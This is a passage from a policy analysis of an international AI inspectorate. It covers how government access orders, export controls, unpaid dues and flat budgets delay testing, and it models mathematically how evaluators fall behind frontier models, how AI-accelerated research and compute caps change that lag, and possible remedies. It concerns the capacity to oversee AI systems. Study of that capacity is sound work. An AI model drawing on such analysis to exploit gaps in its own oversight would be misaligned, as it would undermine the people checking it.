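The last row describes a US government order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for all its customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg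 Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

An inspectorate grading a test with Fable 5 that evening would have had to start again with another grader or wait. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 remained open only to approved organisations (SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*). The Commerce Department never explained the controls (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners.

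Placing inspectors inside the company would not have helped, because the order was based on nationality. Most of an international body's staff would be foreigners in any country where they worked.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving Britain's AISI early access, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had never before missed an Anthropic model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second Anthropic refusal that month and cited reports that OpenAI might follow. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph story that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing American models.

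If that account is right, the government was behind at least some of the refusals. Neither it nor Anthropic seems to have given a reason in public. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's earlier access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of the companies and, officials now suspect, of the US government. If British testers got Mythos 5.1 on the day of the Telegraph story, they were about 40 days late. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the most capable models grows by about 21% in 40 days. That is a small loss, but Britain is one of the United States' closest allies and has a well-regarded institute. A body with Chinese members and staff could expect longer delays.

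### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's government proposed a similar power, in the form of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through an interface. Foreign inspectors could therefore still send questions to a Chinese company's servers, but they might need permission to run a new Chinese model on their own machines. Running it themselves would otherwise protect them from a sudden cut-off.

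Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the draft lets companies export restricted technologies if they follow the rules, but prohibits exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Inspectors would probably never receive the prohibited models. For ordinary open-weight models, the delay has been short so far. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

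A government that can require registration can also delay it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, inspectors could keep those they had already downloaded, and AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public. But inspectors would need another source for newer models. On Raschka's December figures, switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would mean using an evaluator that is 84 days older. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by half in that time. Amazon is American, so inspectors would then rely on one government for both open and closed models.

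### Dues and arrears

Treaty bodies receive both assessed and voluntary contributions. Members agree on a budget, and the treaty obliges each of them to pay an assessed share. Voluntary contributions are gifts, and the giver decides their size and often their purpose. The IAEA gets a lot of both. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of US government spending, lists $95 million for the agency in the State Department's account for voluntary support. That equals about half of the agency's safeguards budget, although some of the $95 million pays for other work.

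An inspectorate funded by dues rather than gifts would still be vulnerable, because the obligation to pay dues is weak. In the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when its debts reach two years' dues, and no court will enforce payment. Under the same rules, a state that owed 22% of an inspectorate's budget could pay nothing for almost two years and keep its vote. Over that period, the time horizon of AI models would double about five times.

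The OPCW's budget crisis shows how unpaid dues can disrupt an inspectorate's work. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes this largely to unpaid American dues. Dallafior told staff that operational work would pause in December, and the organisation may have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post story. If the American share of the budget is 22%, the unpaid 80% comes to €14.6 million, about 70% of the gap.

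The munitions in Syria will be no more dangerous in January than they were in November, but if an AI inspectorate stopped work for a month, the time horizon of the most capable models would grow by 16–21% before it resumed.

A shortfall would also hit the wrong spending first, because salaries are hard to cut quickly and the cuts fall on whatever an organisation can stop buying. The World Trade Organization planned to cut about 10% of its spending in 2026, partly through a hiring freeze and fewer short-term staff, after the United States fell into arrears and other members paid late (Le Poidevin (2026), in *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*). The inspectorate's rough $104 million budget, worked out earlier, included $78 million for people, overheads and contractors and $26 million for their use of AI. If a quarter of the money failed to arrive, the shortfall would be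 $26 million, the whole amount for AI.

Financial rules can make a shortfall worse. Until June 2026 the UN had to return unspent money to its members even when they had never paid it in, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) explains. In a simplified case, members agree a budget of $100 million and pay $75 million, and the organisation spends all of it. Under the rule, the missing $25 million counts as unspent and is deducted from the next year's bills, so members owe only $75 million towards another $100 million budget. If they again pay only three quarters of what they owe, the organisation receives about $56 million. The founders of an inspectorate could avoid this by not adopting such a rule.

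Late payment does harm even when the money eventually arrives. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid its UN and IAEA dues in the last quarter of the year they cover. For most organisations this is a cash-flow problem, but an AI inspectorate would also lose testing capacity. If the newest models' token prices stay flat, the cost of a full AI test multiplies by 3.5 to 5.9 each year, so a dollar that arrives nine months late buys only 26–39% of the testing it would have bought in January.

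### Flat budgets

States can also underfund an inspectorate while paying in full and on time, if they agree a budget that doesn't grow in real terms. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members held its regular budget to "zero real growth", so it rose only with inflation. The agency had more nuclear material to monitor over time, and it managed, though with strain and with the help of donations. However, its workload grew slowly. The quantity of material under safeguards rose by roughly a quarter over most of the 2010s.

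Suppose that an inspectorate has to buy its own tokens, sets aside B dollars a year for them, and today pays c for each test. If the cost grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it can afford

B ÷ (c × g^t) tests

With $10 million a year and an average of $156,000 for a cyber test made up of week-long tasks, this gives:

| | Cost grows 3.5 times a year | Cost grows 5.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
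| This year | 64 tests | 64 tests |
| In one year | 18 tests | 11 tests |
| In two years | 5 tests | 2 tests |

In the third year, then, the same budget would not cover testing one model from each of the five to ten frontier developers for even two kinds of danger. Tests with smaller token budgets would cost less but would understate what the models can do.

Generous states would have trouble too, because they have to agree on a budget before anyone spends it. If they settle it a year before the financial year begins, the inspectorate will spend the average dollar 18 months after they made their estimate. By then, costs will have grown between 6.5 and 14 times. A testing budget would need a formula tied to the price of a test, but finance ministries seldom agree to open-ended formulas.

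### Equipment that member states provide

The IAEA partly made up for its flat budget with in-kind help from member states. The United States set up the first national support programme for safeguards in the 1970s, and about twenty others followed. These programmes develop instruments for the agency, lend it experts, train inspectors at working nuclear plants and analyse samples in national laboratories. An AI inspectorate could receive models, computing power and people to build tests in the same way.

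This support kept the agency's equipment good enough, though seldom new. In the 1980s its inspectors used film cameras to monitor nuclear material. With German and American help, the agency moved to digital cameras around the end of the 1990s and began installing the next generation a little over a decade later, in the early 2010s. Its main laboratory for nuclear samples dated from the 1970s and was not replaced for about four decades. The new laboratory was ready in 2015 and cost about €80 million, towards which states gave a good deal of extra money.

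An evaluator model loses value within months. A donor that handed over an excellent model once a year would leave the inspectors with a tool that was on average six months old. Nuclear inspectors could tolerate such delays, since enriched uranium gives off the same radiation as it did in 1980.

Sharing a model, however, costs much less than developing a camera. The developer has already built the model, and adding another user costs almost nothing beyond the computing power. Expense is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. A government that withheld its model would do so because of what the model can do or what the inspectors might find with it.

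### Whether hosts would want good inspectors

The main objection is that states may want a capable inspectorate to watch their rivals. The best evidence is American support for nuclear safeguards. The United States has been the IAEA's largest donor for decades, mostly because the inspectors look at other countries. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has to accept very little inspection itself.

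The United States would have the most to offer an AI inspectorate and also the most to inspect, so its motives would be mixed. It would want inspectors to have an excellent evaluator for Chinese models but might be slow to provide one for its own. China would have the same motives in reverse. One option is for each country to supply the evaluator for the other's models, since it would want that evaluator to work well. The inspectorate would then be well equipped in China, where the American evaluator would usually be ahead of the models it tested, but in the United States it would rely on a Chinese evaluator several months behind the American models.

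The United States may soon have less need for an international inspectorate. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body for frontier AI, and the White House was soon considering something similar, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Such a body would have access to American models, so an international inspectorate could offer Washington only access to Chinese ones.

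Self-interest has also protected funding less well than the objection assumes. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified two leading non-proliferation agencies as directly advancing American national security, yet both faced limits on their funding. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, describes a complete halt to American funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The arrears at the World Trade Organization and the UN suggest a general reluctance to pay international bodies, with no sign of retaliation for an unwelcome finding, but either motive would leave the inspectors short of money.

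States that withhold money sometimes pay later. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards its debt to the UN, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). States also choose which parts of an international body's work to fund. From 2001 the Bush administration, which did not want to ratify the test-ban treaty, refused to fund the CTBTO's preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying towards the monitoring stations, whose data it wanted. An AI inspectorate might likewise find it easy to raise money for tests of Chinese or open-weight models, but very hard to raise money for resident inspectors in San Francisco.

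A host government is therefore unlikely to cut off an inspectorate's access to models and money completely. More likely, the inspectorate will test some models well but run months late on the ones that matter most.

### Remedies

| Remedy | What it would secure | How a host government could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Money that grows with the industry | Forbid its companies to pay |
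| Guaranteed share of computing power | Tokens whatever their price | Cut off machines on its own soil |
| Treaty duty to supply models | Current and unreleased evaluators | Cite national security |
| Several suppliers | A substitute when one company refuses | Issue one order to all its companies |
| The body's own model | An evaluator nobody can withdraw | Refuse to export chips |

A levy on AI companies' computing spending would be the best cure for flat budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic are together spending about $90 billion a year on computing power. A 0.1% levy would raise $90 million, about as much as AISI gets, and 0.2% would cover the larger of the two rough budgets worked out earlier, $180 million. OpenAI's computing budget tripled in a year, so a levy on it would have tripled too, nearly matching the lower estimate of how fast test costs grow. A host government that collected the money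 could also hold it back, so companies should pay the inspectorate directly, just as oil importers pay directly into the treaty funds that compensate victims of tanker spills.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the firms they rated, a practice that lost them the public's trust in 2008. It recommends that only neutral money pay for setting standards, and that industry money go into shared testing tools. The comparison is weaker for a levy fixed by treaty, because developers could not choose their inspector the way banks chose their rating agencies. Splitting the money this way would still be sensible, and it suits an inspectorate well because the shared tools are the part whose cost is rising so fast.

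A guaranteed share of computing power serves the same purpose without any payment. One thousandth of the five largest developers' fleets would be about 6,100 H100 chips, which should be enough for 300 full tests a year even on very large models. The number of chips would grow as the fleets did. However, this would not give inspectors access to current models, and without that they could run only open-weight ones.

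To get access to models, inspectors need a precise treaty duty. It could require developers to give the inspectorate each model, in a version without safeguards, on the day their own staff begin to use it for ordinary work. Governments would insist on an exception for national security, which the June order cited. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges is a precedent for a narrower exception. It exempts the organisation from export restrictions on articles for its official use. Nobody has tested whether access to an AI model counts as an "article", so a new treaty would have to say that it does.

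The main difficulty would be enforcing the duty. Belfield's penalty, the loss of advanced chips, would seriously threaten most countries but not the United States, whose companies design them. A supplier's promise offers some protection, but little against an order that takes effect immediately. Microsoft has told its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there, but Anthropic had to turn its models off within hours.

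Using several suppliers is the cheapest remedy and needs no treaty. When AISI was waiting for Mythos 5.1 in September, it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. But one government can restrict every supplier in its country. If three American companies each independently withhold their newest model 20% of the time, all three do so at once only 0.8% of the time. If a government order also covers all three 10% of the time, the inspectors have no current American model about 10.7% of the time, and adding a fourth American company would hardly change that. Adding a Chinese company that withholds its model as often, under a government that issues such orders as often, would leave the inspectors with no current model from either country only about 3% of the time. The inspectorate should therefore keep its testing software able to switch between American and Chinese models,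 and should check in advance how their grades differ.

Building its own model would free the inspectorate from every supplier except the chipmakers. The idea already appeals to governments for their own use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions a British coalition, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and warns that restrictions like the June order will push more countries the same way. An inspectorate could not afford this. If one training run cost $5 billion, each of the 21 countries that called for control of frontier AI in September would have to contribute about $240 million, some 55 times its share of a $90 million inspectorate. The inspectorate would also need a new model every few months, and it would become a frontier developer whose models somebody else had to inspect. It could afford to train an open-weight model further for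 grading and for building tests, which might partly make up for the model's age in those two jobs.

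## When the lag stays fixed, grows or closes

If a government holds back every model for the same length of time, inspectors stay a fixed number of months behind. It is worse if their tests improve more slowly than the models, because they then fall further behind every month. A simple calculation that assumes steady rates for both gives a rough idea of how fast the gap grows, but real progress is uneven.

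### Two doubling times

Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, and the length of the hardest tasks that inspectors can validly test doubles every T months. If the horizon is now H hours and the hardest test is X hours long, then t months from now they will be

H × 2^(t/D) and X × 2^(t/T)

The lag, L, is how long ago the frontier's horizon equalled the present length of the hardest test:

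H × 2^((t − L)/D) = X × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L = D × log2(H/X) + t × (1 − D/T)

The lag therefore changes by 1 − D/T months each month. It stays constant if T equals D, grows if T is longer than D and shrinks if T is shorter. Waiting for access and running the test add to the total lag, but they don't affect its growth as long as they take the same time for every model.

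With D at 4.7 months and T assumed to be 8 months, the lag grows by 0.41 months each month, or about 5 months a year. Inspectors who start six months behind would be 11 months behind after one year and 16 after two. Their results would understate the frontier's horizon by a factor of 2.4 at the start, 5 after a year and 10 after two. The table shows the months of lag added per year for other values of D and T.

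| | T = 3.6 | T = 4.7 | T = 8 | T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4.7 | −3.7 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| D = 3.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| D = 2.35 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

The lag can grow by at most one month each month, which happens when inspectors stop building tests. Inspectors can catch up, but slowly. At D = 4.7 and T = 3.6, closing a six-month lag takes about 20 months. After that, tests are ready before the models arrive, and the only remaining delays are getting access and running the tests.

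METR's last two suites give a rough idea of a realistic T. The January 2026 suite measured horizons up to about 16 hours, and the suite Kinniment and colleagues introduced ten months later covers models that finish about 40 hours of human work. T would be 7.6 months if 40 hours were the new limit, but the limit is probably higher, and at 80 hours T would be 4.3 months. A T of 8 months may therefore be too pessimistic for METR, though it seems fair for a new body with less practice.

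### What sets T

Keeping T constant takes more and more work. Timing the 50 tasks in the earlier estimate takes 6,000 expert hours if each task is 40 hours long, 12,000 if each is 80 and 24,000 if each is 160. Ten experts would need 15, 30 and 60 weeks. With a fixed staff, each doubling takes longer than the one before. To hold T at 8 months, inspectors would have to be doing eight times as much work after two years, by hiring people, paying outsiders or giving more of the work to agents.

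More money can't fully solve this problem, because nobody can split one person's attempt at a task among several people. If the frontier's horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach about 815 hours in about 20 months. Working that many hours takes a person about 4.7 months full time, so timing a single attempt would take as long as the horizon takes to double. Well before then, inspectors would have to estimate such times or divide the tasks into stages.

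The lag also depends on the evaluator model. Suppose that doubling the length of the tests takes eight months with today's methods, and that agents can't speed up 3.2 months of that work. An evaluator that does the rest three times faster cuts T to 4.8 months, close to the frontier's doubling time. An older evaluator that does the rest only twice as fast leaves T at 5.6 months, and the lag grows by about two months a year. No evaluator could bring T below 3.2 months, so if the frontier began doubling faster than that, better AI tools alone would not be enough to keep pace.

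### Is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's agents raised their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). By METR's curve, fitted to those four numbers, agents could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time in March, and tasks of about 2.2 hours half the time in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to AISI's.

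At 80% success, the same curves give task lengths of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, hardly any growth. These lengths lie outside the range of the data, but they fit Naam's argument that reliable work on real tasks is improving far more slowly than the benchmarks. His numbers imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI on 1 September, compared with 26.7 hours from an extrapolation of benchmarks. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

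Agents' success on tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster research. In September OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for agents, because the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power would become bottlenecks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

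Planning is closer to what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of taste, the design of experiments. Each model designs experiments on a fixed problem, and the same coding agent runs them all, so the model's coding skill doesn't affect the result. The score is the computing power a human expert needs to reach a given result, divided by what the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 overall (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) when compared with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks.

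This efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But measured by the quality of the final results, the pace did not change, and the doubling time was 14.6 months. The evidence for acceleration therefore depends on the measure used. A test suite with a T of 8 months would fall 7.5 months further behind each year at the three-month rate, but would close a six-month lag in about seven months at the slower one. The study also gave the models their problems, so it did not test whether they can choose good ones.

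The most dramatic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so the group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. They now think that an AI good enough to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

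They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusions. Their biggest source was METR's heavily redacted report. Their forecast is also volatile. Less than three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written that their timelines had barely changed. Their most aggressive forecast at the time gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer.

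IFP, however, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August, and that even full automation of AI research might only keep the present trend going. People may disagree partly because they can see different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), argues that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. Inspectors who tested only released models could therefore miss a fall in D as it happened.

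### Whether inspectors would speed up too

If AI makes developers' progress a times faster and test-building b times faster, the doubling times become D/a and T/b. The lag then stays constant only if

b ÷ a = T ÷ D

With T at 8 and D at 4.7, inspectors must gain 1.7 times as much from AI as developers do. If frontier progress doubled in speed, inspectors would have to build tests 3.4 times faster. The speed-up limit makes that impossible if more than about 29% of that work must stay at human speed.

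The lag may widen because developers get the best tools first and use them more. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while an inspectorate on a treaty budget would use older models and pay for every token. The inspectorate's remaining human work, such as designing new tests, is also work that AI does badly. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Deciding whether a test measures a real danger is one such task.

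The lag could stay constant or shrink because developers have a bottleneck that inspectors mostly don't. New ideas for training models need large experiments, which have to wait for chips however fast agents write code. Lifland and colleagues make the related point that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Test-building is mostly labour, so the same tools could help inspectors more. Suppose agents make technical staff four times as productive at both the developer and the inspectorate. A developer short of chips might progress 1.7 times faster, while inspectors would build tests 2.5 times faster if agents couldn't speed up 20% of their work. D would fall to 2.8 months and T to 3.2, and the lag would grow by about 1.6 months a year instead of 5.

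Poor judgement in AI models would also slow both developers and inspectors, because choosing a research direction is as hard to check as choosing a test. But the inspectorate in this example falls further behind even with the same tools as the developers, and its tools would probably be worse. The lag therefore seems more likely to grow than shrink for at least the next year, unless inspectors can shorten the steps that still need people.

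An acceleration would not lengthen the lag immediately. Suppose inspectors are six months behind and T equals D at 4.7 months, and then D halves. For the next six months they are still working through abilities that appeared at the old pace, so the lag stays at six months, but the factor by which their results understate the frontier rises from 2.4 to 5.9. After that, the lag grows by half a month each month. An inspectorate that reported its lag only in months would look stable for half a year while its results became much less accurate.

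### Where the model breaks down

Abilities arrive in jumps, like the one AISI saw when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the horizon quadruples overnight, the lag grows by a month every month, whatever T is, while inspectors build tests for the range that the jump skipped. At a T of 8 months, covering those two doublings takes 16 months. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps as large as Mythos come every week or every day. Jumps that frequent would look like a smooth trend with a very short D, and no inspectorate could build tests fast enough.

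Tests also arrive in jumps. METR's lag grew month by month while its old suite was saturated, then fell at once when the new suite arrived. T is an average over these jumps. Inspectors could smooth them out by adding a few harder tasks every month instead of replacing a whole suite.

Each danger also has its own D and T. T can be short for cyber tests because software scores them, but not for biology tests that need new volunteers each time. An inspectorate that moved half its test-builders from biology to cyber might keep its average lag constant while its biology tests went out of date, so governments would need a separate lag figure for each danger.

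The lag model matters least when governments only want to know whether an AI model can carry out a particular attack, because inspectors can reuse one valid test of that attack on every new AI model. A test with a threshold of 200 hours, started when the frontier is at 40 hours, has to be ready in about 11 months if D is 4.7 months, or in five and a half months if D halves. Once an AI model has passed it, inspectors would need a new test only if governments set a new threshold.

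This works better for tasks than for rates. If a treaty set its threshold at AI doubling a developer's pace of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic would fall on both sides of it, so the best measurement anyone outside a developer has published would not show whether the company had crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

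## What a cap on computing power would change

Governments could also slow developers down by limiting the computing power that goes into new models. A cap would lengthen D, the number of months the frontier's time horizon takes to double. If inspectors double the length of their hardest tests every eight months (T = 8), as in the last section's example, the lag shrinks only once D exceeds eight months. To raise D from 4.7 months to eight, a cap would have to slow the frontier by at least 41%.

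### What a cap could limit

Most proposed caps limit the number of calculations in a single training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of existing models with more than 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would first have to show the treaty's technical body the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing.

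These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a limit of 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's.

Aguirre would also limit how fast any one AI system may run, to 10^20 calculations a second, or roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. That is closer to a cap on a developer's total computing power, which would stop a company from getting around a limit on single runs by doing many of them. Limiting how many chips factories make is another way to cap the total. Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include such limits.

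Governments could instead cap only the computing power that goes into AI research. The AI Futures Project has proposed reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, which would leave less for building stronger models. IFP prefers a conditional version, under which governments would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and encourage any developer that crossed one to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or improving safety.

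*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab whose accounts put at least 73% of its computing costs outside serving paying customers, so a cap could redirect a lot of computing power. But regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and in Gan's model the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research computing power. Halving a lab's research share would therefore slow progress only to 71% of its previous pace, lengthening D from 4.7 months to about 6.6. Doubling D would require cutting the share to a quarter. The lab's growing supply of chips would also offset the cut. If the supply doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, half the original share would use as many chips after six months as the full share did at the start.

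### Progress without bigger training runs

A cap on the computing power used in a single training run would remove only one source of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of two to six a year. These improvements in algorithms, often called software progress, would continue under a cap.

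Nobody has measured well how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computing power that AI models need. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also have a median of about 10, but they range from 2 to 400 and the researchers consider the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the post objected that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. That is a good reason not to use the figure for progress at the frontier. The figure is still relevant to a low cap, because developers would then spend their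 time rebuilding existing abilities with less computing power, which is what MIRI measured.

Much of the progress probably comes from better data. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text, and they train small models on the answers of large ones (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing power. A student model seldom surpasses its teacher, so distillation would help a developer under the cap match the best earlier models more than surpass them.

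Post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long run, also matters. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks the gain from reasoning models was as large as the gain from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The paper also notes that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

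Some evidence suggests that a cap would also slow software progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the previous design at 10^15 calculations and 28 times at 10^17. If training runs had never grown, most of that gain would not have appeared. But the experiments used runs at least 100,000 times smaller than a modern one. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computing power, so larger runs can't explain that improvement.

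Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer, as AISI's cyber tests showed. With a larger token budget, an agent can run its code, notice a mistake and try another approach without new training. A cap on training would leave developers with spare chips for this. Chips are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the same computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work.

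Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) warns that if running models for longer makes them dangerous, governments may have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. Monitoring use is much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

### How long the tests would take to catch up

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived the rule that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power for research and development, so if that growth halves, D doubles. Their evidence comes from two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and they don't consider it decisive. They also assume that experiments, not researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. AI agents that make research faster without more experiments would invalidate the rule,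 which is a bigger concern now than it was in 2025.

Suppose, then, that a cap doubles D from 4.7 months to 9.4, and that the inspectors start six months behind. Six months at the old pace is 6 ÷ 4.7, or about 1.28 doublings. Each month the tests gain 1/T doublings and the frontier gains 1/D, so

months to catch up = (6 ÷ 4.7) ÷ (1/T − 1/D)

T = 8: 1.277 ÷ (0.1250 − 0.1064) ≈ 69 months

T = 5: 1.277 ÷ (0.2000 − 0.1064) ≈ 14 months

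At T = 8, the lag rises from six months to just over ten before it starts to fall, because for about ten months the inspectors are still building tests for abilities that appeared at the old pace. Their results still become more accurate. They understate the frontier's horizon by a factor of 2.4 on the day the cap begins, 2.1 a year later and 1.8 after two years. Without a cap, the factor would be about 5 after one year and 10 after two.

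Whether a real cap would double D depends on the uncertain figure for software progress. Suppose the cap freezes training runs at their present size, runs had been growing fivefold a year, and software progress continues unchanged. If it multiplies efficiency by s each year, the share of the frontier's speed that survives the cap is

log s ÷ (log s + log 5)

| Software progress a year | Speed that survives | D under the cap (months) | Catch-up at T = 8 | Catch-up at T = 5 |
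|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 15.6 | 21 months | 9 months |
| 3.5 times | 44% | 10.7 | 40 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 50% | 9.4 | 69 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 59% | 8.0 | never | 17 months |
| 50 times | 71% | 6.6 | never | 26 months |

If software progress is 10 times a year, Epoch AI's best guess, an inspectorate with a T of 8 months would stay about as far behind as it was. One with a T of 5 months would catch up in every row, so it is safer for inspectors to build tests faster than to rely on slow software progress. If many innovations depend on scale, the upper rows are more realistic. Longer running times would instead lower D. Slower recent growth in training runs would also lower it, because a cap would then remove less growth. If runs had only been doubling each year and software progress were 10 times a year, D would rise to just 6.1 months.

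A cap far below the frontier would do more. If training the best current models took 10^27 calculations, a training run at MIRI's limit would use a thousandth as many. Software progress would take three years to close that gap at 10 times a year, and more than six at 3 times a year. Until then, new models would be weaker than the best existing ones, and the frontier could advance only by running existing models for longer and giving them modest post-training.

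### What the inspectorate gains and what it has to do

A cap would slow the growth in testing costs by slowing progress at the frontier. With a doubling time D of 9.4 months, the length of the tasks that inspectors need would grow 2.4-fold a year. The tokens needed for a full test would grow 1.9- to 2.4-fold a year, compared with 3.5- to 5.9-fold without a cap. The $10 million testing budget that buys 64 cyber tests this year would buy 26 to 34 next year with a cap and 11 to 18 without one.

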